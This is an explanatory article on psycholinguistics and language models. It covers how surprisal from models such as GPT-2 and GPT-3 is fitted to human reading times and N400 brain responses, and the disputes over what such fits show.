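# Do language models process meaning as people do? Evidence from the N400 and reading times

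## What is measured in readers and in language models

Psycholinguists study how people produce and understand language, partly by measuring small differences in timing and brain activity. People read a likely word faster than an unlikely one, and the unlikely word evokes a larger electrical response in the brain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to assign a probability to whatever may come next. Researchers therefore calculate how improbable a word is under a model and check whether human reading times or brain responses rise and fall with that number.

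One pair of sentences will do for all the measures:

- He spread the warm bread with butter.
- He spread the warm bread with socks.

The "socks" sentence comes from *Reading Senseless Sentences* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1980), which first reported the brain response now known as the N400. Later papers, including *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* (2021), supply the "butter" version as a control. The 1980 experiments compared average responses to different sentences, some with sensible endings and some without.

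### Brain responses

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at the scalp, which comes from the summed slow electrical changes of many neurons (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*). The response to any one word is tiny compared with the brain's other activity, so it can't be measured from a single presentation. Researchers instead present many words of the same kind, align the recordings to the moment each word appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the word tends to cancel. If that background activity is random, it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so averaging forty trials cuts it to about a sixth. The remaining wave is called an event-related potential, or ERP. Its peaks are named for their direction and approximate timing, so the N400 is a negative peak about 400 milliseconds after the word appears.

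In Kutas and Hillyard's study, each person read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second, with each word on screen for a tenth of a second. In two of the experiments, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that did not fit, either moderately ("He took a sip from the waterfall") or strongly ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). These words produced a negative wave, the N400, which began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared, peaked near 400, and was larger for strong misfits than for moderate ones. Subtracting the average for sensible endings from the average for strong misfits left a peak of roughly 8 to 10 microvolts. In a third experiment, the sentences all made sense but some final words were printed in larger letters, and these produced a late positive wave instead. So the N400 is related to meaning and does not occur in response to everything unexpected.

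Both "socks" and "butter" produce an N400. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, describe the N400 as large by default and smaller when the context has made the word easier. On that description, the effect to explain is the smaller N400 for "butter". For their statistics, researchers reduce the N400 to a single number per word and reader, but they calculate it in different ways. Kutas and Hillyard took the area of the wave between 300 and 600 milliseconds. Michaelov and colleagues used data from 334 people in nine British laboratories, in which the N400 was the mean voltage between 200 and 500 milliseconds over six electrodes at the centre and towards the back of the head. Researchers still disagree about whether the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory or fitting that meaning into the sentence.

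The P600 is a positive wave about 500 to 800 milliseconds after the word. Beres links it to sentences that are ungrammatical or continue in a way readers do not prefer. *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* contrasts "The cat will bake the food", which is grammatical but nonsensical and evokes an N400, with a version in which "will eating" replaces "will bake" and evokes a different kind of response. This division between meaning and grammar is not exact, since violations in music and arithmetic also evoke P600s.

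### Reading times

In self-paced reading, people press a key to bring up each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. The method is inexpensive but a little imprecise. Difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next word or two, because people press the key before they have fully processed the word. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) therefore look at the critical word and the two after it. They also discard times below 100 or above 3,000 milliseconds, average over readers, and leave out the last word of each sentence, where people may pause to finish interpreting the sentence. In "He spread the warm bread with socks," the critical word comes last and would be left out, so suppose that the sentence continues with "before breakfast."

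Eye tracking allows normal reading. The eyes move in jumps and rest between them, and each rest is a fixation. Suppose a reader lands on "socks" for 240 milliseconds, fixates it again for 180, jumps back to "bread" for 200, returns to "socks" for 260, moves on to "before", and at the end of the sentence glances back at "socks" for 150. (The figures are invented.) The standard measures then come out like this:

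| Measure | What it counts | "socks" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first fixation on the word, alone | 240 ms |
| First-pass time, or gaze duration | All fixations from landing on the word until the eyes first leave it | 420 ms |
| Go-past time | Everything from landing on the word until the eyes move to its right, including time on earlier words | 880 ms |
| Total time | Every fixation on the word, early or late | 830 ms |

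So one word has four reading times, and the longest is almost four times the shortest. Psycholinguists usually take the early measures to reflect recognising the word, as *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) does with first fixation and gaze duration. They usually take the later measures to include work on fitting the word into the sentence. A number from a language model may fit one measure but not another.

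Readers also skip many words, and studies handle these differently. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) counts a skipped word as zero milliseconds, whereas *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) leaves it out. As an example of typical reading times, the 45 Chilean readers of short Spanish passages in the second study spent a mean total of 364 milliseconds on each word they fixated, with a median of 281.

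According to a large N400 review cited by Beres, reading times and ERPs rarely show the same pattern. This is perhaps because a reading time includes everything that happens before the eye or finger moves on, while the N400 covers only a few hundred milliseconds.

### What people predict and what they find plausible

A cloze test measures how predictable a word is to people. Participants see a sentence with the end missing and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who give it. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, reproduce one item from a set of 3,085, in which the most common answers after "The baby's face puckered when she ate something" were "sour", "salty", "bitter" and "slimy", in that order. For the bread sentence, a large majority would probably answer "butter" and nobody would answer "socks".

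Cloze probability can't distinguish between words that nobody gives. In the data that Michaelov and colleagues used, thirty people completed each sentence, so the smallest cloze probability above zero was one in thirty. A reasonable word that nobody happened to think of, such as "marmalade", would score the same as "socks". Each participant also gives only their best guess, and producing a word at leisure may not draw on the same expectations as reading one quickly.

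For plausibility ratings, participants read the whole sentence, including the critical word, and rate how much sense it makes. Predictability and plausibility often go together, but a plausible word can be unpredictable. "Don't touch the wet dog" is a sensible sentence, yet most people would have continued with "paint", and "dog" evoked a larger N400 than "paint" in a later experiment by Kutas and Hillyard. Their 1980 paper used a rating somewhere between predictability and plausibility, from 1 for "expected" to 7 for "totally unexpected". Ordinary endings averaged 1.39, moderate misfits 6.28 and strong misfits 6.96.

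### From next-word probabilities to surprisal

A language model such as GPT-2 splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and produces a score for each of the roughly fifty thousand tokens in its vocabulary. A final step rescales the scores into next-token probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. A researcher can enter "He spread the warm bread with" and look up the probability of "socks" without asking the model a question. Even a word that no human participant would supply has a probability above zero.

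Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 0.5 has 1 bit and one with 0.25 has 2. A word with probability 0.001 has 9.97 bits. If a model gave "butter" a probability of 0.6 and "socks" one in a million, their surprisals would be 0.7 and 19.9 bits. When a word consists of two tokens, their probabilities multiply and their surprisals add, so tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 make a word with a probability of 0.005 and a surprisal of 6.6 + 1 = 7.6 bits.

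Cloze tests are a poor instrument for this purpose because of the logarithm. Yoshida and colleagues point out that on a logarithmic scale the step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 is as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.99. With thirty people, words at 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.01 would all usually score zero, so the test would miss the first step and show the second as large but of unknown size.

A word's surprisal depends on its context and on the model used to calculate it. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the multilingual model mGPT gave the Spanish passages a mean surprisal of 4.64 bits per word. When it could use only the previous three words, the mean rose to 7.48.

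### Surprisal theory

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues stress the difference between surprisal, which is only a number, and surprisal theory, the hypothesis that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. A hypothesis that links a quantity in a model to something measurable in people is called a linking hypothesis. Researchers have justified this one in two quite different ways.

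The older account comes from Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. Hale used a grammar whose rules carry probabilities estimated from a sample of parsed newspaper text. At each point in a sentence, the prefix probability is the sum of the probabilities of all analyses that fit the words so far. A new word can rule out some of these analyses, so the sum either stays the same or falls. Hale proposed that a reader's effort comes from ruling out analyses, and measured it as the logarithm of the ratio of the old sum to the new one. This equals the word's surprisal under the grammar.

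The test case was "The horse raced past the barn fell". It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell, but most English speakers first take "raced" as the main verb. In Hale's small grammar, "fell" has a surprisal of 5.9 bits, while no other word exceeds 1 bit. "Fell" rules out every analysis with "raced" as the main verb, which lowers the prefix probability about sixtyfold. On this account, the difficulty comes entirely from how much probability the word eliminates, and the reader does not go back and repair anything.

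Levy (2007; journal version 2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same quantity without choosing a grammar. In this account, a reader holds degrees of belief over all the complete structures the sentence might turn out to have, and each new word changes those beliefs. Levy stipulates only that a word's difficulty equals the size of that change, measured by relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is the average, weighted by the new beliefs, of the logarithm of new belief divided by old.

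Take four possible structures with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a next word that only the last two allow. The probability of that word was 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Once it arrives, the first two structures drop to zero, and the others must grow to fill the space, to 0.75 and 0.25. Both have grown by the same factor, 5, which is 1 divided by 0.2. The average of the logarithm is therefore just the logarithm of 5, or 2.32 bits, and the surprisal of a word with probability 0.2 is also 2.32 bits. In general, with $P_k$ for the beliefs after $k$ words:

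$$\sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\,\log \frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = \log \frac{1}{P_k(w_{k+1})} = -\log P_k(w_{k+1})$$

The proof assumes that each structure $T$ contains the words of the sentence and that the context outside the sentence stays fixed while the reader takes in the word. The first condition matters because, if the beliefs were about meaning alone, a reader who expected either "sofa" or "couch" with equal probability would hardly change those beliefs on seeing "couch", even though its surprisal would be 1 bit. The result is therefore about beliefs over sentences with their structure, and it does not show that surprisal measures how much a reader has learned about the world.

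Levy also argued that if difficulty depends only on surprisal, the way a reader represents grammar can affect difficulty only through the word probabilities it yields. He therefore calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". Two systems that assign the same word probabilities make the same predictions about reading, even if they work differently inside, so researchers can use probabilities from a neural network that has no explicit grammar.

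### Predicting, explaining and working alike

Model surprisal may be high at "socks", where the N400 is also large, and this match may hold over thousands of other words. Concluding from this that the model processes sentences as people do would conflate three claims.

The modest claim is that surprisal *predicts* the human data, meaning that knowing the model's surprisal values improves forecasts of reading times or voltages. The evidence is strong for reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which surprisal predicted unseen reading times in eleven languages, and another study of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets in which reading time rose linearly with surprisal.

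If surprisal *explains* the data, then "socks" is hard because the reader had given it a low probability. But surprisal could predict the data well for other reasons. "Bread" and "butter" are related in meaning and also often appear together in text, so a brain that responded only to relatedness would produce N400s that a next-word predictor could forecast fairly well. In *What's surprising about surprisal*, Slaats and Martin (2025) use simulations to argue similarly that surprisal's success with human data can mislead people trying to work out mechanisms. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, goes further and proves that for practically any pattern of difficulty, there is some language model whose surprisal matches it. If so, a match explains something only when there was a reason, independent of the reading data, to think that the model's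 probabilities resemble the reader's.

The claim that readers and language models *work alike* is about the steps by which each arrives at its expectations. Even a true explanation in terms of surprisal would not establish this claim, because Levy's bottleneck rules out the inference. Levy gives the example of a finding that reading times follow the probability of a word given only the word before it. This would not show that the mind keeps a table of word pairs, since any system with sensible expectations would show some such pattern, whatever its internal workings.

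Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the next-word probabilities of three models of similar size, GPT-2, RoBERTa (2019) and Pythia (2023), with human cloze answers. The best correlation with the human answers was 0.45, while the final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated with each other at 0.92. The researchers also calculated what each model would have predicted at every intermediate layer. In GPT-2, the probabilities of the words that people had supplied changed sharply at the last layer, whereas in Pythia they built up gradually. If two models can produce such similar probabilities through different intermediate steps, a correlation of 0.45 between a model and a group of people is weak evidence about how people arrive at their predictions.

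## How a model's surprisal is fitted to human data

Researchers who report that surprisal predicts reading times or the N400 nearly always rely on a regression, an equation that estimates a measurement from several quantities at once. The steps are similar across studies, but each involves choices, some of which change the result.

### From a text to a slope in milliseconds

Some researchers write their own sentences so that they can change the context while keeping the critical word the same. Others give people ordinary prose and analyse nearly every word. Public English datasets of this second kind include the Provo corpus (55 short passages), the Dundee corpus (newspaper editorials) and GECO (an Agatha Christie novel). Ordinary prose yields far more data, but its predictable words also tend to be common and short, so the regression has to separate the effects of predictability, frequency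 and length.

The researchers then run the text through a language model and record the surprisal of each word, usually giving the model everything earlier in the passage as context. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024), some participants read to answer a question and others read a paragraph for the second time, so the researchers also calculated surprisal with the question, or a first copy of the paragraph, placed before the text. The amount of context can change the estimated effect of surprisal. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in surprisal on the logarithm of reading time was 0.073 when mGPT had twenty words of context and 0.050 when it had three.

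The next step is to add controls, which are properties that affect reading regardless of context. Word length and frequency are standard because people spend longer on long words and rare ones. Frequency is often expressed as unigram surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's overall share of text. Since difficulty with one word can slow the next, most analyses also include the length, frequency and surprisal of the preceding word, and Yoshida and colleagues include the two preceding words. The N400 needs other controls. Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021), in *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, included the word's concreteness, its position, its similarity in spelling to other words, and the voltage just before it appeared.

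Each reader contributes many measurements, and some people read more slowly than others. A mixed-effects regression allows for this by estimating a shared slope and each reader's deviation from it. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) gave each reader a separate baseline speed and sensitivity to each predictor.

Here is an invented example, with word length as the only control. Suppose that the regression comes out, in milliseconds, as

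$$\text{reading time} = 220 + 5 \times \text{letters} + 3 \times \text{surprisal}$$

The slope of 3 means that each extra bit of surprisal adds 3 milliseconds. With the earlier values of 0.7 bits for "butter" and 19.9 for "socks", the predicted times are 220 + 30 + 2 = 252 milliseconds for "butter" and 220 + 25 + 60 = 305 for "socks". Real slopes are about this size. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023), each bit added 2 to 4 milliseconds. The Spanish readers in *From Exposure to Expectation* took about 1.3 per cent longer to read a word for each extra bit, which is 3.6 milliseconds on a word that takes 281.

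To test whether surprisal improves the predictions, researchers also fit a baseline regression with only the controls. This might be 240 + 5 × letters. They then use both equations to predict the times of a new reader, who spends 230 milliseconds on "butter" and 330 on "socks".

| | Observed | Baseline | With surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "butter" | 230 ms | 270 ms | 252 ms |
| "socks" | 330 ms | 265 ms | 305 ms |
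| Sum of squared errors | | 5,825 | 1,109 |

The usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a regression gives to the observed times. If both regressions assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the sum of squared errors lowers the score by that sum divided by 20,000 (twice the square of 100). Adding surprisal therefore raises the log-likelihood by (5,825 − 1,109) / 20,000 = 0.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.12 per word. This gain over the baseline is the model's psychometric fit. Real gains are far smaller. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) plots them in thousandths of a nat per observation.

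Testing a regression on new data matters because any extra predictor, even a useless one, improves the fit to the data used to estimate the regression. Oh and colleagues fitted their regressions to about half of each dataset and calculated the gain in log-likelihood on a separate quarter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is an alternative that needs no held-out data. It equals twice the number of estimated parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. In the Spanish study, adding surprisal from mGPT with three words of context gave a test statistic of 37.8, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood. The extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so the AIC fell by 35.8.

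### Models score tokens, experiments time words

GPT-2 splits "crowbar" into "crow" and "bar". Multiplying the probabilities of the two pieces gives the right probability for "crowbar". But the probability for the word "crow" is too high, because it includes cases where the text continues as "crowbar". Szewczyk and Federmeier corrected for this. Oh and colleagues point out that without a correction, the probabilities of "car" and "carpet" after "I sold the" could add up to more than one. They count the space after a word as part of the word, so "car" receives only the probability of "car" followed by a new word.

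Kiegeland and colleagues argue that such repairs don't go far enough. They say researchers should first choose their units of text and then convert the model to those units by summing the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same thing. What counts as a word isn't obvious even in English. "Don't" could be one word or two, and the comma is part of the number in "1,000" but not part of the word in "end, he said". Several recent studies dropped every word next to a punctuation mark, even though commas are known to affect reading.

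Their own test used GPT-2 Small and the eye movements of 46 people reading twelve Wikipedia excerpts. With any word-like unit, surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration and total reading time. For first fixations, when the researchers divided words by simple spelling rules, surprisal significantly improved prediction if the space between two words counted as part of the earlier word, but not if it counted as part of the later one. Using single letters as units gave no significant gain on any measure. The sizes of these gains can't be compared across units, because changing the unit also changes the observations and controls.

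### Test passages in the training data

Many of the passages in reading datasets are online, and language models learn from huge amounts of online text. A model that had memorised a passage would give its words low surprisal even where human readers hesitate.

Oh and colleagues searched for the passages of five reading datasets in two training collections, the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Only passages from the Provo dataset appeared in full in both, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times. The researchers then trained three models of different sizes on about 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than eleven tokens with any test passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well than the smaller ones, so leakage of test passages into the training data does not cause this pattern, which researchers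 call inverse scaling. Leakage can exaggerate the pattern, though. When the researchers trained the same models further on the test passages, the fit to reading times got worse, most of all for the larger models.

The search catches only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrase. It also requires access to the training data.

### How much of the effect is word frequency

People read common words faster, and these words are also more predictable on average. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, found a correlation of 0.57 between frequency and surprisal, and a regression cannot separate their effects where either could explain the same variation in reading times.

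Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely a word is in its context than in text at large, and it equals unigram surprisal minus surprisal. Using PMI in place of surprisal changes how much of the predicted time a regression attributes to frequency. Suppose that "socks" has a unigram surprisal of 14 bits, and that the invented regression gains a frequency term of 1 millisecond per bit. Frequency then adds 14 milliseconds and surprisal, rounded to 20 bits, adds 60, for a total of 74. The PMI of "socks" is 14 − 20 = −6 bits, so the word is 64 times less likely after "warm bread with" than elsewhere. A regression with slopes of 4 on frequency and −3 on PMI gives 56 + 18, also 74. The two regressions make the same prediction for every word, but frequency accounts for 14 of the 74 milliseconds in the first and 56 in the second.

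So evidence for surprisal from regressions like these equally supports a theory in which readers respond to how strongly a word is associated with its context. To isolate the effect of context, Opedal and colleagues removed the part of surprisal that word frequency could account for and used only the remainder. With surprisal from mGPT, this remainder explained much less of the variation in gaze durations from eleven languages than ordinary surprisal did. Because this method credits frequency with everything the two predictors share, they also tried crediting surprisal with it, and frequency still explained more in most of the languages. The full regression predicts reading times equally well however the overlap is assigned, but much of a large surprisal effect may come from words being rare.

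*Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) reports that short-range word patterns also predicted reading times, even after the regression included surprisal from the full context. This is a problem for Levy's claim that surprisal is a causal bottleneck.

### Logarithmic or linear

Surprisal theory predicts that reading time is linear in the logarithm of a word's probability. The main rival account holds that readers partly prepare likely words in advance, in proportion to how likely they are. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. At 3 milliseconds per bit, surprisal theory predicts that the less likely word takes 10 milliseconds longer to read. If preparation could save at most 60 milliseconds, the rival account predicts a difference of only about half a millisecond, because readers would prepare very little for either word.

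Smith and Levy (2013) estimated word probabilities from counts of three-word sequences and found a logarithmic relation between probability and reading time over six orders of magnitude in probability. In *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) objected that such estimates correlate at about 0.8 with word frequency, which itself has a logarithmic effect on reading, so frequency might explain the curve. They ran a controlled experiment in which each of 216 words appeared in three contexts that made it highly, moderately or barely predictable. For example, "glasses" followed "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" in the first and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear" in the last. Average cloze probabilities were 91, 20 and 1 per cent. On the linear account, the drop from 91 to 20 should slow readers nearly four times as much as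 the drop from 20 to 1. On the logarithmic account, it should slow them about half as much, since the two drops are 2.2 and 4.3 bits. The reading times of 216 people followed the linear pattern, as did the results of a picture-naming experiment and a pooled analysis of eight older eye-tracking studies.

The cloze scores are the weak point because, with about ninety people per context, a single answer is about 1 per cent. This makes the scores imprecise at low probabilities, where the two accounts disagree most. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, estimate that matching a language model's precision there would take millions of answers per context. They used a language model to estimate word probabilities for six datasets of ordinary reading and compared regressions on unseen data. Raw probability did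 worst. Surprisal did better than its square root or its square, and a regression that could fit any curve did no better than a straight line in surprisal.

The same researchers, in *Are word predictability effects really linear?* (2024), reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's reading times. Reading times were linear in probability when it was measured by cloze scores, as published, but linear in surprisal when the probabilities came from GPT-2 Small, over a range of at least 8 nats (about 11.5 bits). GPT-2 also assigned probability to continuations that people rarely produce in a cloze test. After "The web had been spun by the large", nearly everyone thinks of a spider, but "multinational" is also possible. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, repeated the experiment with eye tracking. First-fixation and gaze durations varied with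 the logarithm of probability, most clearly with GPT-2's estimates.

This is a fairly strong case for the logarithmic relation in reading, and much of the dispute seems to have come from the measuring instrument. The exact curve is less certain, because Shain and colleagues found that many slightly different shapes fitted almost equally well. With surprisal from the larger models GPT-J and GPT-3, a curve that bends upwards fitted better. They suspect that leakage is partly responsible for GPT-3's result. If the model had seen the test passages, its surprisal would be too low for the hardest words, which would make a straight line look like a curve.

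The N400 behaves differently. Szewczyk and Federmeier took probabilities from the largest GPT-2 and reanalysed recordings from five experiments with 138 people in all. In the first experiment, for words with a cloze probability of at least 5 per cent, the N400 shrank in proportion to probability. The other words had cloze scores at or near zero, yet their N400s varied by more than 4 microvolts, in line with the logarithm of GPT-2's probability. A single equation with both terms described the whole range best:

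$$\text{N400} = \beta_1 \log p + \beta_2\, p + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the two slopes and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logarithmic term contributed more to the fit (23.2 units of log-likelihood against 3.9) and lasted longer, while the linear term faded about 400 milliseconds after the word. Shain and colleagues looked for the same mixture in reading times but did not find it. Raw probability improved the fit in only two of their six datasets, and in the larger of these, more likely words took longer to read. For the expected words, cloze scores predicted the N400 better than GPT-2 did.

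### Why the strongest models are seldom tested

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, describe a shift from counts of word sequences to recurrent neural networks and then to transformers such as GPT-2. Most researchers still use small, open transformers. *OneStop*, a recent eye-tracking dataset from 360 readers, includes surprisal values from GPT-2. Yoshida et al. (2026) and Kiegeland et al. (2026) also used GPT-2, while Michaelov and Levy used Pythia, whose developers released its training data along with copies of the models saved at many points during training. Studies that cover several languages often use mGPT.

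Researchers have several reasons to use small, open models. Small models fit reading times better. Among the five that Shain and colleagues compared, GPT-2 Small did best, ahead of GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters. Open training data also lets researchers check whether a model has already seen the test sentences, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps the data private. Researchers also need the probability of any word they choose. Michaelov and colleagues could get this for GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface, but an interface that returned only finished text, or only the few most likely next words, would not give the probability of an unlikely word.

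Cotterell sees a problem with choosing models by their fit to human data. Researchers compare many models and report the best, and later studies adopt it, so the human data have already influenced the choice of the model that is supposed to explain them. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), researchers went further and trained a language model directly on reading times.

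## How well surprisal predicts the N400

### The first correlations

For decades, researchers predicted the N400 from cloze probability, which requires a new group of volunteers for every set of sentences. An early study of sentence-final nouns used model probabilities instead, but the effect it found disappeared once the analysis controlled for how strongly each sentence pointed to a particular ending. Frank, Otten and colleagues had more success with ordinary prose in *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (2015), which extended their conference paper *Word surprisal predicts N400 amplitude during reading* (2013). Twenty-four people read 205 sentences from three little-known novels, one word at a time. Three kinds of model supplied the probabilities: one based on counts of short word sequences, a probabilistic grammar of the kind Hale used, and a small recurrent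 neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before.

The researchers compared several measures of a word's informativeness with six ERP components, so a few matches were likely to occur by chance. They therefore searched for relations in the data of twelve readers and tested those relations on the other twelve. Of the four they found, only the one between surprisal and the N400 held up. The N400 grew by about 0.2 microvolts for each standard deviation of surprisal, and by about 1 microvolt over the whole range of surprisal. Experiments with specially written sentences, in which only the last word varies, typically produce a difference of about 4 microvolts.

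The better a model predicted the sentences, the better its surprisal fitted the N400. This is good evidence against a confound, which would also have to explain why better models fit better. Part of the effect, though, arose because function words such as "the" and "of" have lower surprisal and smaller N400s than content words. The effect was weaker among content words alone and not reliable among function words alone.

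### Eleven experiments and two recurrent networks

We can't tell from a correlation over ordinary prose which properties of a sentence produce it. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, therefore returned to controlled experiments. They ran the original sentences from eleven published experiments through two recurrent networks, one from 2016 trained on a billion tokens and one from 2018 trained on 90 million. They then checked whether each significant difference in the N400 matched a corresponding difference in surprisal.

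| Contrast | Example | N400 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, related or unrelated word | Going to the library to borrow a "book", "page" or "sofa" | Smallest for "book", then "page", then "sofa" | Same order |
| Typical or untypical word | Prosecutors accuse "defendants" or "sheriffs" | Smaller for "defendants" | Same |
| Sensible or nonsensical word | The boat sailed down the river and "sank" or "coughed" | Smaller for "sank" | Same |
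| "Most" or "few" | Most or few prosecutors accuse "defendants" | Larger after "few" | No difference |
| Pronoun gender | The aunt heard that "she" or "he" had won the lottery | No difference at the pronoun | Higher for "he" |
| Nonsense with or without a grammatical error | The chef entrusted the recipe "to carrots" or "carrots" | No difference | Higher without "to" |
| Right or wrong verb form | The murder had been "witnessed" or "witnessing" | No difference | Higher for "witnessing" |

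Surprisal tracked the N400 where the contrast was about meaning, but it was too sensitive where the contrast was about grammar. The two networks gave different results in a few places, including for words related to the expected one, such as "chew" in place of "eat" after "The pizza was too hot to". Such words evoke a smaller N400 than unrelated words do, but in the experiment that used this sentence, only the larger network gave them a lower surprisal.

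Some of the mismatches are more serious than others. Surprisal has no measurement noise, so a small difference in it easily reaches statistical significance, while a voltage difference of similar importance may go undetected in a few dozen readers. This could explain some of the rows in which only surprisal differed, but not the result for "few", where the readers' response changed and surprisal did not.

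*Different kinds of cognitive plausibility* (2021) found that transformers predict the N400 better than recurrent networks do. *Understanding the role of statistics in the predictive processing of language* (Michaelov, 2024) reports that better language models fitted the N400 better overall, but that predictions after words like "few" got worse in larger models.

### Surprisal against human guesses

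Michaelov and colleagues tested whether surprisal or cloze probability predicts the N400 better, and tried to make the comparison as favourable to cloze as they could. From the data of the 334 readers, they removed every word that nobody had supplied in the cloze test, which left 94 sentences and 15,551 trials. They also tried both raw cloze scores and their logarithms. The logarithm, or cloze surprisal, fitted very slightly better, so they compared the eight language models against it.

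GPT-3 (2020) surprisal predicted the N400 clearly better than cloze surprisal did, with an AIC 11.4 lower. RoBERTa (2019) and ALBERT (2019) also did better, with AICs 8.4 and 6.5 lower than cloze. A difference of 4 is a common threshold for a meaningful gap. BERT (2018) roughly tied with cloze, while GPT-2 (2019), one other transformer, and the two recurrent networks from the 2020 study did worse. Adding GPT-3 surprisal to a regression that already contained cloze surprisal significantly improved the fit, but adding cloze surprisal to one that contained GPT-3 surprisal did not.

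These gains are small in absolute terms. GPT-3's surprisal raised the log-likelihood by about 20 nats in total, or 0.0013 per trial, and its lead over cloze was less than a third of that. Small gains are expected because single EEG trials are so noisy, but other predictors could still improve the fit.

The comparison may also have been unfair, despite the researchers' precautions, because each sentence had only about thirty answers. A word given by one person in thirty could plausibly be the answer of anywhere from 0.1 to 17 per cent of the wider population, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 10 to 2.5 bits. Such random error in a predictor weakens its fit. GPT-3's probabilities contain no sampling error, so they could fit the N400 better than thirty people's guesses do, even if ten thousand people's guesses would fit it better than GPT-3's probabilities.

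Later evidence suggests that counting only exact matches does put cloze at a disadvantage. In *When Meaning Matters Most*, Arkhipova, Lopopolo and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual exact-match score with a "semantic cloze" score, which measures how predictable a word's meaning is. In two datasets, of 26 and 334 readers, semantic cloze explained significantly more of the N400 than exact-word cloze did. None of the four language models in the comparison, which included RoBERTa and ALBERT, outperformed it. The lead that RoBERTa and ALBERT held over cloze in 2021 therefore seems to have depended on how the human answers were scored. GPT-3, the strongest model in the earlier comparison, was not one of the four.

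*Clozing the Gap* (2026) points out that language models can also make predictions that an average reader can't, because they draw on billions of training examples and have perfect access to the earlier text.

### Predictability, plausibility and relatedness in one experiment

There are two competing accounts of the N400. On the preactivation account, context activates features of likely words before they appear, so less work remains when one of them arrives. On the similarity account, a word is easier to process when its meaning overlaps with that of words already read, without any prediction. Nonsense sentences give the similarity account some support. "Stars" evokes a smaller N400 in "When the moon is rusted, it is available to buy many stars" than in a similar string without a related word, though it is hard to see how anyone could predict "stars" there. Some researchers think both processes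 operate.

Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, set out to separate them. Fifty people read sentences built from 125 beginnings, each with four possible endings:

| Ending of "It's hard to admit when one is..." | Type | Mean cloze | Mean plausibility rating (1 = very plausible, 5 = very implausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | Best completion | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| incorrect | Related to the best completion | 2.3% | 1.5 |
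| lonely | Unrelated | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| screened | Implausible | 0% | 4.3 |

"Incorrect" and "lonely" are equally plausible and have equal cloze scores, so a difference in N400 between them should come from the relation of "incorrect" to "wrong". "Lonely" and "screened" differ mainly in plausibility. As expected, the N400 was smallest for the best completions, larger for the unrelated endings and largest for the implausible ones. The related endings evoked almost the same response as the best completions, although their cloze probability was much lower.

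The main predictor was surprisal from the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Its rivals were cloze probability, the plausibility ratings and two measures of similarity to the context. To measure similarity, the researchers used GloVe and fastText, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers (a vector, or embedding) derived from the company the word keeps in text. They averaged the vectors of all the earlier words in the sentence and took the cosine of the angle between this average and the vector of the final word:

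$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For example, if vectors had two numbers, a context at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to a word at (4, 3) and 0 to a word at (4, −3).

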